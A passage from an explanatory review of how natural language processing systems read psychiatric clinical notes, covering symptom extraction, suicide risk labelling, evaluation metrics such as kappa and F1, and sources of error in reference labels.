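# How automated reading of clinical notes compares with clinicians on psychiatric symptoms, diagnosis and suicide risk

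## What the systems read, what they produce and what it means to match a clinician

Mental health clinicians write down most of what they learn about a patient in ordinary prose. Hospitals keep these notes in electronic health records, alongside the patient's prescriptions, visits and diagnostic codes. Researchers use natural language processing, the branch of computing that turns human language into data, to build software that reads the notes. Such a system may turn a note into a list of symptoms, a severity rating, a diagnosis or an estimate of the patient's risk of attempting suicide.

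A system can match a clinician in two senses. It may read a note as accurately as a clinician reads the same note. Or its output may be as close to the patient's actual condition, or to what later happens to the patient, as a clinician's own judgement. The two can differ because a note contains only what the person who interviewed the patient chose to write down.

### What a psychiatric note contains

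Admission notes, clinic letters and discharge summaries differ in length and purpose, but a full psychiatric assessment usually contains a history, a mental state examination, a statement of risk and a plan.

The history covers why the patient has come, how the symptoms developed and what happened before. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition* recommend that the first evaluation include past diagnoses, past treatments and the patient's response to them, earlier admissions and any history of trauma. The history therefore combines present and past information, some from the patient's memory and some from relatives or older records.

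The mental state examination is psychiatry's counterpart to the physical examination and records what the clinician observed and heard during the interview. StatPearls' *Mental Status Examination*, an entry in an online medical reference work, divides it into appearance, behaviour, motor activity, speech, mood, affect, thought process, thought content, perceptual disturbances, cognition, insight and judgement. For mood, the clinician quotes the patient's own description, while affect is the clinician's interpretation of the patient's expression. Suicidal ideation belongs under thought content, where the clinician should distinguish a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts of taking one's life, and ask about plan and intent.

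In the risk statement, the clinician estimates the patient's suicide risk and gives the factors behind it. The American Psychiatric Association recommends documenting both, but acknowledges that no clinician can review or write down every factor that might matter. The plan then describes the treatment, where it will take place and any safety measures.

An invented line shows what a reader of such notes has to sort out: "Mood 'fine', affect flat, denies suicidal thoughts, overdose two years ago, mother died by suicide." Of the three references to suicide or self-harm, one is a denial, one concerns the past and one concerns somebody else. A search for the word "suicide" would find this note but reveal almost nothing about the patient's present state. Even a perfect reading can miss what patients are experiencing, since they sometimes deny it. StatPearls advises clinicians to record whether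 a patient who denies hallucinations seems to be talking to someone who is not there.

### Why the symptoms are in prose

Psychiatry has few laboratory tests, so diagnosis and treatment rest on detailed observation of the person, which clinicians record in prose. They also rely on prose because structured symptom scales have not proved feasible in routine care outside specialist services, according to Jackson, Patel and colleagues (2017) in *Natural language processing to extract symptoms of severe mental illness*. A diagnosis cannot replace a description of symptoms, because two patients with schizophrenia may share many symptoms or very few. Jackson and colleagues used records from the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which serves about 1.2 million people. In these records, demographic details and questionnaires have their own fields, while the history, mental state examination,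 diagnostic formulation and management plan are free text, according to *Delays before Diagnosis and Initiation of Treatment*, a study of bipolar disorder that used the same records.

The same division applies to risk factors. *Identifying Predictors of Suicide in Severe Mental Illness* describes how the developers of a suicide risk tool for people with severe mental illness searched Oxford records for its 17 predictors. They found eight in structured fields but needed free text for the other nine, including previous self-harm and a parent's suicide.

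Diagnostic codes fill some of the gap, but they are used for billing and statistics, and their categories are coarse. Bode, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying Undiagnosed High-Risk Suicidality Cases by Matching Patients* that the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard code list, has a code for current suicidal ideation but none for a history of it. The American version of the list also has no good way to record whether a person who self-harmed meant to die. Attending doctors had documented that intent for 79 (38%) of the injuries in *An emergency department medical record review for adolescent intentional self-harm injuries*.

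Even when a code exists, staff may not use it. *Children and Young People Presenting in a Pediatric Emergency Department* describes patients in north-west England who all attended with suicidal ideation. Clinicians chose the code for suicidal thoughts 10% of the time, and the most common code was "social problems". Coding was better but still imprecise in *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, which compared codes with chart review for 600 emergency visits. The codes identified 105 of the 144 visits that involved suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged 98 of the other 456.

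Notes can reveal some cases that coders miss, but searching them can also produce many false positives. In *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, Zhong, Karlson and colleagues (2018) used codes from a Boston hospital group to identify 196 women with possible suicidal thoughts or behaviour during or soon after pregnancy. From a review of 50 charts, they estimated that 149 were true cases. They then ran software over the notes of a sample of 5,282 of the more than 270,000 women without such a code. It flagged 486 women, of whom an estimated 146 were true cases, based on a review of 100 charts. The notes thus yielded about as many true cases as the codes had, but seven in ten of the flags were wrong. Because the software searched only a small sample of the women without a code, the number of uncoded cases in the whole system was presumably much larger.

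### The systems and the research on them

*Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent count of this work. It covers 101 studies of English psychiatric notes, published from January 2021 to December 2025 and drawn from a search of seven databases.

Rule-based systems, which match text against dictionaries and hand-written patterns, account for 36 of the studies. Another 34 used hybrid systems, in which rules find the relevant passages or features and a statistical model trained on labelled examples uses them to produce the result. Fifteen studies used deep learning, in which a neural network learns which features of the text matter, and ten used older machine learning with features that people chose. Only six used large language models, which people can instruct in ordinary language and which may need no labelled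 examples. The search closed in mid-December 2025, so work from 2026 is missing. The field still relied mainly on rules when large language models were already in wide use elsewhere.

Almost all the data are closed for privacy reasons, so outsiders can seldom rerun a published comparison on the same notes. The 101 studies drew on 42 medical institutions and one public database, MIMIC-III, which contains hospital records from Boston. Because the South London trust supplied the data for 24 studies, its clinicians' writing habits have a large influence on the evidence. Rao and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias, so their count measures the amount of work but not its quality. Their search may also have missed papers on single disorders because it required general psychiatric terms in the title or abstract.

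### Four tasks behind one phrase

Authors use phrases like "clinician-level performance" for at least four tasks. The tasks differ in what the system produces and in the information available to the human it is compared with.

| Task | What the system produces | Human comparator | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what a note contains | Symptoms or events marked present, absent or past | Annotator reading the same text | The annotators' agreed reading |
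| Rating severity | A score or a stage | Psychiatrist reading the same note, or clinician who rated the patient in person | A consensus rating of the note, or the score from the interview |
| Assigning a diagnosis | One or more disorders | Treating clinician who met the patient, or psychiatrist reading the same note | The recorded diagnosis, an expert panel's decision or a research interview |
| Predicting a later event | A risk over a stated period | Treating clinician making a forecast at the same moment | Whether the event happened |

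**Finding what a note contains.** An annotator is a person who labels text according to written guidelines. Jackson and colleagues had a psychiatrist or a trained research worker label individual sentences. A sentence counted as positive if it stated that the patient had poverty of speech (very little spontaneous talk). It counted as negative if it stated that the clinician had examined the patient for poverty of speech, or if it explicitly denied the symptom. The labels depend on what the clinician wrote, not on the patient's real condition. If a patient hid hallucinations and the clinician wrote "denies hallucinations", an annotator and a system would both be right to mark hallucinations absent, even though the patient had them.

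**Rating severity.** A system's severity ratings can be compared with psychiatrists' ratings of the same note or with scores from an interview. When psychiatrists rate the note, they and the system have the same evidence, so close agreement is possible in principle. Leng and colleagues, in a study that Rao and colleagues summarise, had OpenAI's GPT-4o stage cognitive impairment from records and found almost complete agreement with experts. When the comparison is with an interview score, part of the evidence is not in the note, and a psychiatrist who had only the note would miss it too.

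Turner, Coenen and colleagues (2022), in *Information extraction from free text for aiding transdiagnostic psychiatry*, tried this harder comparison on Dutch notes. Their system scored sentences that described a change, in the simplest case +1 for an improvement and −1 for a deterioration, and averaged the scores for each patient. They compared these averages with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which a clinician completes after an interview, in 120 patients. In a model that also included prescriptions and legal status, a one-point rise in the average symptom score was associated with a Hamilton score about 3.7 points lower at the end of treatment. This association is a fairly modest kind of evidence. It shows that the notes contain information about severity, but not that the system would give a particular patient the same score as the clinician.

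Systems that assign a diagnosis are usually compared with the treating clinician, who has met the patient and may have known them for years. Clinicians tend to write their diagnosis in the note, so a system can match them simply by copying it. A fair test requires removing the diagnosis from the text or having a second psychiatrist read the same text. Even then, the recorded diagnosis is an imperfect standard because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, clinicians in routine practice do not necessarily apply research criteria.

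**Predicting a later event.** Whether a prediction was right depends on what happened afterwards, so it has to be checked against hospital or death records, which have errors of their own, and not by rereading the notes. Rao and colleagues list a system that predicted mental health crises among 59,750 NHS patients and another that predicted suicide after discharge among 448,788 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Results from such studies show how well a system ranked patients by risk. Showing that it ranked them better than clinicians would require the clinicians' own predictions for the same patients over the same period.

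Detecting suicidal behaviour in clinical notes is easily confused with predicting it. *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* used separate groups of patients for the two tasks. Among patients with suicidal behaviour, the most common documents were emergency department notes in the detection group and routine progress notes in the prediction group. Predicting an overdose from routine progress notes is much harder than recognising one in the emergency note that describes it, and a high score on detection is not evidence that a system can predict suicidal behaviour.

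### How to score the comparison

Suppose annotators read 1,000 notes and find that 100 of them document suicidal ideation. A system flags 120 notes, 85 of them correctly. It therefore misses 15 notes that document ideation, wrongly flags 35 that don't, and correctly leaves the other 865 unflagged.

| | Ideation documented | Ideation not documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 true positives (TP) | 35 false positives (FP) | 120 |
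| Not flagged | 15 false negatives (FN) | 865 true negatives (TN) | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most published results are some combination of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 85 / 100 = 0.85 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 865 / 900 = 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 85 / 120 = 0.71 |
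| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 170 / 220 = 0.77 |
| Raw agreement, or accuracy | (TP + TN) / all notes | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 |
| Kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.146 / 0.196 = 0.745 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, an average that is low if either is low.

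The 95% agreement is the least useful figure in the table because 865 of the 950 notes on which the system and annotators agree contain no suicidal ideation. A program that flagged nothing would still agree with the annotators on 90% of all notes while missing every case.

Kappa corrects for this by accounting for the agreement two raters would reach if each flagged notes at random but kept their own flagging rate. The system flags 12% of notes and the annotators 10%, so by chance both would flag 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of the notes and both would leave 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792 unflagged, for a total chance agreement of 0.804. The most they could agree beyond chance is therefore 1 − 0.804 = 0.196. Their actual agreement exceeds chance by 0.146, so kappa is 0.146 / 0.196, or about 0.74.

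In published results too, high accuracy can hide very low recall. For sentences about a change in general well-being, Turner and colleagues reported an accuracy of 95%, but a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.385. These figures are consistent with 20 of the 328 test sentences describing such a change, and the system finding 5 of them and raising one false alarm. On that count, rejecting every sentence would have given an accuracy of 94%. Turner and colleagues attributed much of the failure to Dutch verb forms that their word lists missed.

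Agreement between human raters also has to be corrected for chance. In Jackson and colleagues' project, annotators agreed on 93% of the passages about insomnia and 91% of those about hallucinations, but kappa was lower for insomnia (0.69) than for hallucinations (0.81). The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 77% on insomnia and 53% on hallucinations.

A different weakness of positive predictive value is that it depends on how common the target is. If the 100 relevant notes in the example were among 10,000 notes instead of 1,000, the same system would still find 85 of them, but false alarms would rise to 385. Its positive predictive value would drop from 0.71 to 0.18, while its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. Positive predictive value will therefore be much higher on a test set that researchers have enriched with positive cases than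 on an ordinary ward, and the drop is severe for an event as rare as suicide.

Many systems give each note or patient a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the system raises a flag. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and costs specificity. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up performance across all cut-offs. Pick one case and one non-case at random:

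AUC = P(case scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. With 100 cases and 900 non-cases, there are 90,000 pairs of one case and one non-case, and a system with an AUC of 0.90 ranks the equivalent of 81,000 of them correctly. AUC measures only ranking. It does not measure calibration, which is whether about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk go on to have the event, or how many false alarms a ward would face at the cut-off it uses.

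The most important measure depends on how the system will be used. Jackson and colleagues preferred precision to recall, reasoning that clinicians repeat themselves, so a symptom missed in one note will probably appear in another. That reasoning works for research on long records, but not for a tool meant to catch a single mention of suicidal intent on the night of admission.

A kappa or F1 value alone cannot show that a system matches a clinician. A second clinician has to do the same task on the same notes, so that the system's agreement with a clinician can be compared with the agreement between two clinicians. Jackson and colleagues' annotators reached an average kappa of 0.83 across 15 symptoms. If two psychiatrists agreed that well on the 1,000 notes, a system at 0.745 would fall short of them, but if they reached only 0.65, the annotators' figure for irritability, the same system would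 agree with a psychiatrist more closely than a colleague does.

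## Making reference labels from clinicians' notes and ratings

A reference label is the answer that researchers score a system against. In psychiatry, researchers usually take their labels from clinicians' readings of notes, scores on rating scales or diagnostic codes. A high kappa or F1 means little without knowing how the labels were made.

### Choosing and labelling the notes

Researchers first decide which notes to label. A random sample shows how common a symptom is in ordinary notes, but it requires a lot of reading when the symptom is rare. If one note in a hundred mentions a suicide attempt, an annotator has to read about 10,000 notes to find 100 mentions. Many teams therefore use keywords or diagnostic codes to find notes likely to mention the symptom.

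Mascio, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Impairments in Schizophrenia*, used keywords to select sentences for annotation. They drew 14,000 sentences from South London records of patients with schizophrenia, each containing a term linked to attention, memory or another mental ability. This saved a great deal of reading, but the search could miss a sentence such as "lost the thread twice during the interview", and annotators would then never see it. The 93% recall they report therefore applies only to sentences that the keyword search had found.

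The choice of annotator depends on how much judgement the labels need. Two medical students labelled these sentences, using guidelines that clinicians helped design. They had to accept "shows poor concentration" and reject both "shows good concentration" and a sentence about the concentration of lithium in the blood. They agreed on 93.7% of the labels, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. Deciding whether a patient who took an overdose meant to die is much harder, and two psychiatrists may disagree about it, as they do about diagnoses.

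If only one annotator labels the notes, researchers can't tell how many labels another reader would have changed. Adding a second annotator shows where readers differ, but someone still has to settle the differences. The annotators can talk until they agree, or a senior clinician can decide. Discussion may just produce the more senior person's answer, and both methods replace the disagreement with a single label. Researchers who want to compare a system with clinicians therefore need to keep each annotator's original labels.

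If a note doesn't mention suicidal thoughts, the clinician may have asked and heard a denial, asked and not written down the answer, or never asked. Researchers often label all three cases "absent". Brown, Currier and colleagues (2015), in *Detection and Classification of Suicidal Behavior and Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Behavior*, counted emergency patients as controls if their admission notes did not mention self-harm. In Mascio and colleagues' system, a patient whose notes mention no cognitive problem scores 0, the same as a patient whom a clinician tested and found unimpaired.

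Mascio and colleagues' results suggest how misleading this can be. They compared their score from the notes with the cognitive item of the Health of the Nation Outcome Scales, which UK clinicians complete routinely. The clinicians' average rating rose from 0.5 among patients in their twenties to 1.1 among those over 70, while the average score from the notes fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The two are not directly comparable, since the clinicians rated severity and the system counted areas of difficulty. But Mascio and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to notice attention problems in educational settings. If so, part of the difference reflects where people looked for problems.

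An earlier emergency department study, summarised by Brown and colleagues, distinguished between clinicians judging suicidal ideation absent and not mentioning it. Among patients who reported ideation on a questionnaire, clinicians also identified it in 59%, judged it absent in 34% and wrote nothing about it in 7%. A label with only two values would merge the last two groups. Counting a missing mention as absence is most defensible where staff have to ask a question and record the answer, and least defensible outside psychiatry. In *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, Swedish investigators reviewed the physical-health records of people who had died by suicide and found that only about a quarter had any mention of suicidality in their final two years.

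### The ScAN dataset

*ScAN* (Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues, 2022) labelled suicide attempts and suicidal ideation in part of MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database, and released the labels. Researchers who complete the required training and sign an agreement can also obtain the notes.

Rawat and colleagues selected 697 hospital stays with codes for suicide or overdose. These stays contained 12,759 notes, and one trained annotator labelled the sections most likely to be relevant. A senior physician independently labelled 330 of the notes, or 2.6%. The two agreed on every hospital stay but on only 85% of the sentence labels, and the annotator revised the labels after they discussed their differences. Agreement on hospital stays was easier to reach because the codes had already selected the patients, and 518 of the 601 stays with a verdict on a suicide attempt were positive. The disagreement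 on sentences is more worrying because, if the physician would have disagreed as often about the other 97% of notes, roughly one sentence label in seven depends on who read the note.

The annotator could mark a passage about a suicide attempt as positive, negative or unsure, and a passage about suicidal ideation as positive or negative. Everything else was neutral, so the dataset distinguishes text that doesn't mention an attempt or ideation from text that reports a denial. One patient had taken an overdose of Tylenol and also told his father that he had tried to hang himself. The annotator marked the hanging as positive and the overdose as unsure, because no note established what the patient had intended by the overdose.

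Rawat and colleagues dropped this distinction when they trained their system. Of 17,723 annotations about attempts, only 170 were negative, too few to learn from, and 2,738 were unsure. They merged the two groups, reasoning that clinicians generally let the patient leave in both situations. Unsure cases make up 94% of the merged class. A system that reproduced the merged labels perfectly would label an overdose that psychiatrists had judged accidental the same as one whose intent nobody had established.

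Garg, Rao and colleagues analysed these choices in *Before the Labels* (June 2026). They argue that ScAN's labels describe suicidality as clinicians documented it, within a single hospital stay, and on the assumption that a reader can infer intent from the text. To see which distinctions the labels had lost, they searched 15,585 labelled passages for signs of negation, uncertainty or reference to the past. Of the 897 passages labelled as present ideation, 27.8% contained historical markers such as "history of", "prior" or "years ago". Some patients who had suicidal thoughts only in the past may therefore have the same label as patients who were suicidal during their hospital stay.

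The 27.8% comes from a keyword search across three sentences, so it would count "history of asthma" next to a current suicidal thought. Garg and colleagues also used a second method, which counts a historical word only if it probably applies to the labelled passage. That method gave 12.5%. They regard their estimates as conservative, but the gap between the methods suggests that 27.8% could be too high. The evidence is stronger for the 770 passages about attempts that are filed under an unspecified code in the dataset. The keyword search found historical wording in 67.8% of them, and the narrower method found it in 50.4%.

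Garg and colleagues did not train a classifier on ScAN, so they cannot say whether the mixed labels cause errors, and they do not claim that the labels are wrong. They predict that a system trained on these labels would flag too many old suicidal thoughts as current and give unreliable probabilities when intent is unclear. They also expect its accuracy to vary by section of the note. In discharge summaries, 83.6% of labelled passages had no sign of negation, uncertainty or past reference, compared with 49.9% in histories of the present illness. Anyone with access to the data could test these predictions by training one system on the merged labels and another on the original ones.

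### From the patient to the written note

A label can match the notes and still be wrong about the patient. In an invented example, a patient thinks every day about taking an overdose but fears that admitting it will put her in hospital. When a doctor asks, "No thoughts of harming yourself?", she shakes her head, and the doctor writes "denies suicidal thoughts". The next doctor copies the sentence into a new note, a coder enters only depression, and an annotator, reading the notes correctly, marks suicidal ideation as absent.

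Some patients withhold suicidal thoughts. Richards, Whiteside and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had reported no suicidal ideation on a questionnaire at a health care visit and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some said they had not been having suicidal thoughts at the time of the visit. Others said they had withheld them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy. For the first group, "absent" was the correct label on the day of the visit, even though they later attempted suicide.

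These labels also depend heavily on whether and how the clinician asks about symptoms. Brown and colleagues cite surveys in which patients spontaneously reported suicidal ideation or an attempt at 0.6% of emergency visits. When staff asked patients who had not raised the subject, 3.0% to 11.6% reported ideation. Garg and colleagues point to research showing that some clinicians phrase the question in a way that invites a denial, as the doctor in the example did. In primary care, doctors may rarely ask. *Depression symptomatology and diagnosis* compared 304 patients' questionnaires with their physicians' documentation. Fifty-five patients reported thoughts of death or suicide, but physicians had elicited such thoughts from only one. Agreement between the questionnaires and the documentation was close to chance for every symptom of depression.

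Psychiatrists record more than this, but still much less than patients report. For *Agreement between self and psychiatrist reporting of suicidal ideation* (2018), McClure, Tal and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 377 veterans at a psychiatric emergency clinic. Suicidal ideation was reported by 199 veterans (53%) but indicated in psychiatrists' notes for 80 (21%). The two accounts differed for 164 veterans, and in 97% of these cases the veteran's was more severe. Psychiatrists documented no ideation for 120 of the veterans who had reported it, including 31 who had a suicide plan. It is unclear from these figures whether these veterans didn't tell the psychiatrist what they had marked on the form, or whether the psychiatrist heard it and left it out of the notes.

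Clinical notes record suicide attempts more clearly than suicidal thoughts. Brown and colleagues interviewed 254 patients at three psychiatric emergency departments with standardised questions and compared the results with the admission notes. The interviews and notes agreed well on whether the patient had attempted suicide in the past week (kappa 0.76), but the notes did not identify 23 of the 128 attempts (18%). Eleven of those 23 notes mentioned no self-harm, and the other 12 described the event as something other than a suicide attempt. The missed attempts were, on average, potentially less lethal than the others. Two people who read the same charts agreed almost perfectly, so careless reading cannot explain the missed attempts.

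Clinicians can also report more suicidality than other measures do. In *Agreement between self- and clinician-rated suicidal symptoms in a clinical sample*, a study of 328 young adults, clinicians tended to rate patients as more suicidal than the patients rated themselves. In *Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients*, clinicians likewise found suicidal ideation more often than a structured diagnostic interview did. Over a third of the additional patients had thoughts of death, which the clinicians had counted as suicidal ideation and the interview had not. Some apparent errors are therefore disagreements about definitions, which annotation guidelines have to settle before labelling starts.

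Clinicians also write with later readers in mind, including lawyers and coroners. At Barwon Health, an Australian regional service, staff must complete an 18-item suicide risk checklist when a patient enters care, every 91 days after that and at discharge. Tran, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, state that the checklist's primary purpose is medico-legal, to document that somebody considered the risk. They still used the ratings as the clinicians' predictions when they compared clinicians with a statistical model. A clinician who enters "low" to complete a required form may not have made a careful forecast. The paper is good evidence that the checklist serves a legal purpose, but Tran and colleagues did not measure whether that purpose changed the ratings.

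Clinicians' word choices can vary with the patient's race. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, analysed 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre. They looked for fifteen descriptors, including "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant", and trained a model to recognise when the writer had used one negatively about the patient. The odds of having at least one negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors. The ratio was 2.88 when they excluded patients with mental health, substance use or delirium diagnoses.

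These were general medical notes, but the finding matters for psychiatric labels because some of the same words describe signs of illness. An annotator would normally label "agitated" as agitation. If clinicians apply the word more readily to Black patients, an annotator who follows the guidelines perfectly will label more of them as agitated, and a system trained on those labels will learn the pattern and still score well. Sun's team did not test whether this happens. They also could not establish how much the wording reflected individual bias, and they note that "noncompliant" may describe a patient who distrusts doctors or cannot afford the treatment.

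A later paper, *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, reports a similar difference between Black and White patients in maternity notes. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found that patients with sickle cell disease had higher odds of a negative descriptor than other Black patients, but similar odds to patients with opioid use disorder. They suggest that bias against patients with sickle cell disease may have more to do with opioid use than with race.

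Doubt about the patient's truthfulness may be a bigger problem in psychiatry, where the patient's account is often the main evidence. An annotator who reads "claims to hear voices" must decide whether it counts as a hallucination. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review, describes one study in which physicians' notes on Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of wording that questioned what the patient reported. Openly stigmatising terms are rare. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* reports them in 0.6% of 15 million American notes, and in 1.7% of notes by social workers, counsellors and psychologists.

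Staff copy much of their text from earlier notes, and some now edit drafts written by software, so whatever the first clinician writes may reappear in later notes. An annotator who finds "denies suicidal thoughts" in five notes may be reading one answer from the first day and four copies of it.

### From the note to the code and the label

Researchers can avoid annotation by using diagnostic codes as labels, but Rawat and colleagues and Garg and colleagues both warn that codes capture only about 3% of suicidal ideation and 19% of suicide attempts. The figures come from *Monitoring Suicidal Patients in Primary Care Using Electronic Health Records* (Anderson, Pace and colleagues, 2015), a study of patients with newly diagnosed depression at eight primary care practices between 1998 and 2011. A rule-based program found suicidal ideation in the notes of 1,025 of 15,761 patients, 30 of whom had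 a matching code. It found an attempt in the notes of 86 patients, 16 of whom had a code.

These are percentages of the patients a program flagged, and the program made mistakes. When Anderson and colleagues checked it by hand, its specificity ranged from 0.911 to 0.964. If its specificity were 0.964 across all 15,761 patients, about 550 of the 1,025 flags would be false, and the true coding rate for ideation would be closer to 6% than 3%, which is still very low. A questionnaire gave a similar result without relying on the program. Of the 85 patients who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days, four had a code for suicidal ideation.

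The 3% and 19% are thus reasonable evidence that primary care doctors rarely coded suicidality in those years, but they are poor estimates of how often a hospital would code it today. In the study of children's emergency visits described earlier, codes identified most visits involving suicidal ideation.

When a code is present, it is often correct, but this also varies. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, the report of an American trial, cites earlier research in which 96% of ideation codes and 85% of attempt codes were correct. Among the children's visits, only about half of the ideation codes were correct. Researchers who use codes as reference labels will count many correct detections as false alarms, because nobody coded what the system found in the note.

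Human annotators can overlook what a text contains. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the US National Violent Death Reporting System, which holds narratives about suicides, based on coroners' and police records, and structured fields completed by staff called abstractors. Only 5% of the entries are checked by two people. Ranjit and colleagues had Llama 3, an open large language model from Meta, answer 50 of the yes-or-no items from the narratives alone. Its answers matched the abstractors' 85% of the time on average, and less often for items about mental health.

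For six items with low agreement, a suicide prevention expert then read 150 narratives on which the model and the abstractor disagreed and 150 on which they agreed, without seeing either answer. The abstractor's entry conflicted with the narrative in 38% of the disagreements and 13% of the agreements. The model's written reasoning sometimes cited context that an abstractor may have missed. In one example about family stress, it linked a history of domestic violence with concern about a daughter's suicidal thoughts.

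The disagreements were a good place to look for labelling errors, but the expert sided with the abstractor in 62% of them. Ranjit and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the model had reported depressed mood or a mental health problem and the abstractor had not. In 70% of these, the model had relied on circumstances such as money trouble or personal conflict, which do not count as evidence under the official guidelines. Abstractors also work from fuller records than the narrative, so an entry that conflicts with the narrative may still be true of the person who died.

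### What label errors do to a score

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a symptom, and that the labels have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 against the truth. These values are realistic. In Brown and colleagues' study, admission notes had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.94 for recent suicide attempts, if the interviews are taken as the truth.

| | Symptom truly present | Symptom truly absent | Total |
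|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled present | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Labelled absent | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose a perfect system identifies exactly the 200 patients who have the symptom. It flags 160 of the 200 patients labelled present, so its measured sensitivity is 0.80. It leaves 760 of the 800 labelled absent unflagged, so its measured specificity is 0.95. Its kappa with the labels is 0.75. The 80 disagreements are counted as system errors, although the labels are wrong in every case.

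A second system makes the same errors as the clinicians. It agrees with every label and scores 100%, although it misses 40 patients who have the symptom and wrongly flags 40 who do not. A third system gets the lowest score, although it is more accurate than the clinicians, with a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a true specificity of 0.97, and makes its errors independently of theirs.

| System | Sensitivity and specificity against the truth | Sensitivity and specificity against the labels |
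|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.80 and 0.95 |
| Better than the clinicians, independent errors | 0.90 and 0.97 | 0.73 and 0.93 |
| Copies the clinicians' errors | 0.80 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

A system that reads the notes well can reproduce these errors and still score 100%. That score would fairly measure how well it reads the notes, but it would badly overstate how accurately it identifies the patient's condition.

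The perfect system's scores match the labels' own sensitivity and specificity only because the labels contain equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms. The distortion is much worse for a rarer symptom. If 5% of patients had the symptom and the labels had the same sensitivity and specificity as before, more than half of the positive labels would be false, so the perfect system's measured sensitivity would drop to 0.46.

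### Better labels and their cost

More annotators help when the errors come from reading the notes, but they can't recover what the patient never told the doctor. They also take a lot of time. Ranjit and colleagues needed three people and three months to label 634 death narratives for contact with lawyers, after spending about four weeks developing the guidelines on 350 others. The material was distressing enough that a supervising expert held check-ins every two weeks. The annotators reached high agreement (0.88 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa). When a language model drafted the guidelines and an expert corrected its mistakes, the expert spent only 3.5 hours, and a model that followed those guidelines did about as well as one that followed the manual guidelines.

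An adjudicator should settle disputed labels without seeing which answer came from a person and which from the system. The adjudicator should also read a random sample of the agreements, because checking only the disputes, though less work, misses errors that the person and the system share. For most of the six difficult items, Llama 3 and the abstractors agreed on about two-thirds of the narratives. At the error rates that the expert found, about 13 of every 100 entries would be disputed and inconsistent with the narrative, and another 9 would be inconsistent but undisputed.

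Garg and colleagues recommend keeping "unsure" as a separate category, or at least reporting results for each category before and after merging. Keeping it separate adds little annotation work, but it complicates training and leaves some categories with few examples. They also propose linking a patient's hospital stays so that labels can distinguish current from past ideation. This requires records that can be linked over time.

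Finding errors that arise before anyone writes the note requires a second source of information. A standardised interview is the most thorough. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Brown and colleagues used, takes about 2 to 15 minutes. But they needed interviewers with a master's degree or doctorate, and could enrol only patients who came during business hours and could consent. This presumably excluded many of the most disturbed patients. Questionnaires are cheaper, and patients may give answers on them that they would not give face to face.

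Neither clinical records nor patients' own reports are a fully accurate measure of suicidal behaviour. In the study of adolescent outpatients, the structured interview missed 10% of those whose records documented suicidal behaviour. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* summarises a Danish study that followed 243 patients after a suicide attempt. Seven attempts in hospital records did not appear in the patients' own reports, while nine patients reported an attempt that was not in the records. The paper also summarises an Austrian survey in which 15 of the 60 people who reported an attempt had not intended to die or had stopped before acting.

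Researchers can combine sources to make a label. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* counted an attempt if either the medical record or the patient's follow-up survey contained one. This finds attempts that one source would miss, but it also includes the false positives from both.

A cheaper compromise is to interview a random subset of the patients whose notes the annotators label, and to report the system's results against both the labels and the interviews. The subset cannot be very small. If 20% of patients have the symptom, 200 interviews will find about 40 cases. With 40 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 for the labels would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.90.

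## Extracting symptoms from a note

This invented line from a clinic note is enough to compare the ways of extracting symptoms: "Denies hearing voices now; mother reports low mood since March, attempted overdose 2019." Most clinicians would read it like this.

| Phrase | Status | Time | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing voices | Absent | Now | Patient |
| Low mood | Present | Since March | Patient, according to the mother |
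| Attempted overdose | Happened | 2019 | Patient |

Even this reading involves some guesswork. The wording could mean that the mother took the overdose, and it doesn't show whether the person who took it meant to die.

### Keyword lists

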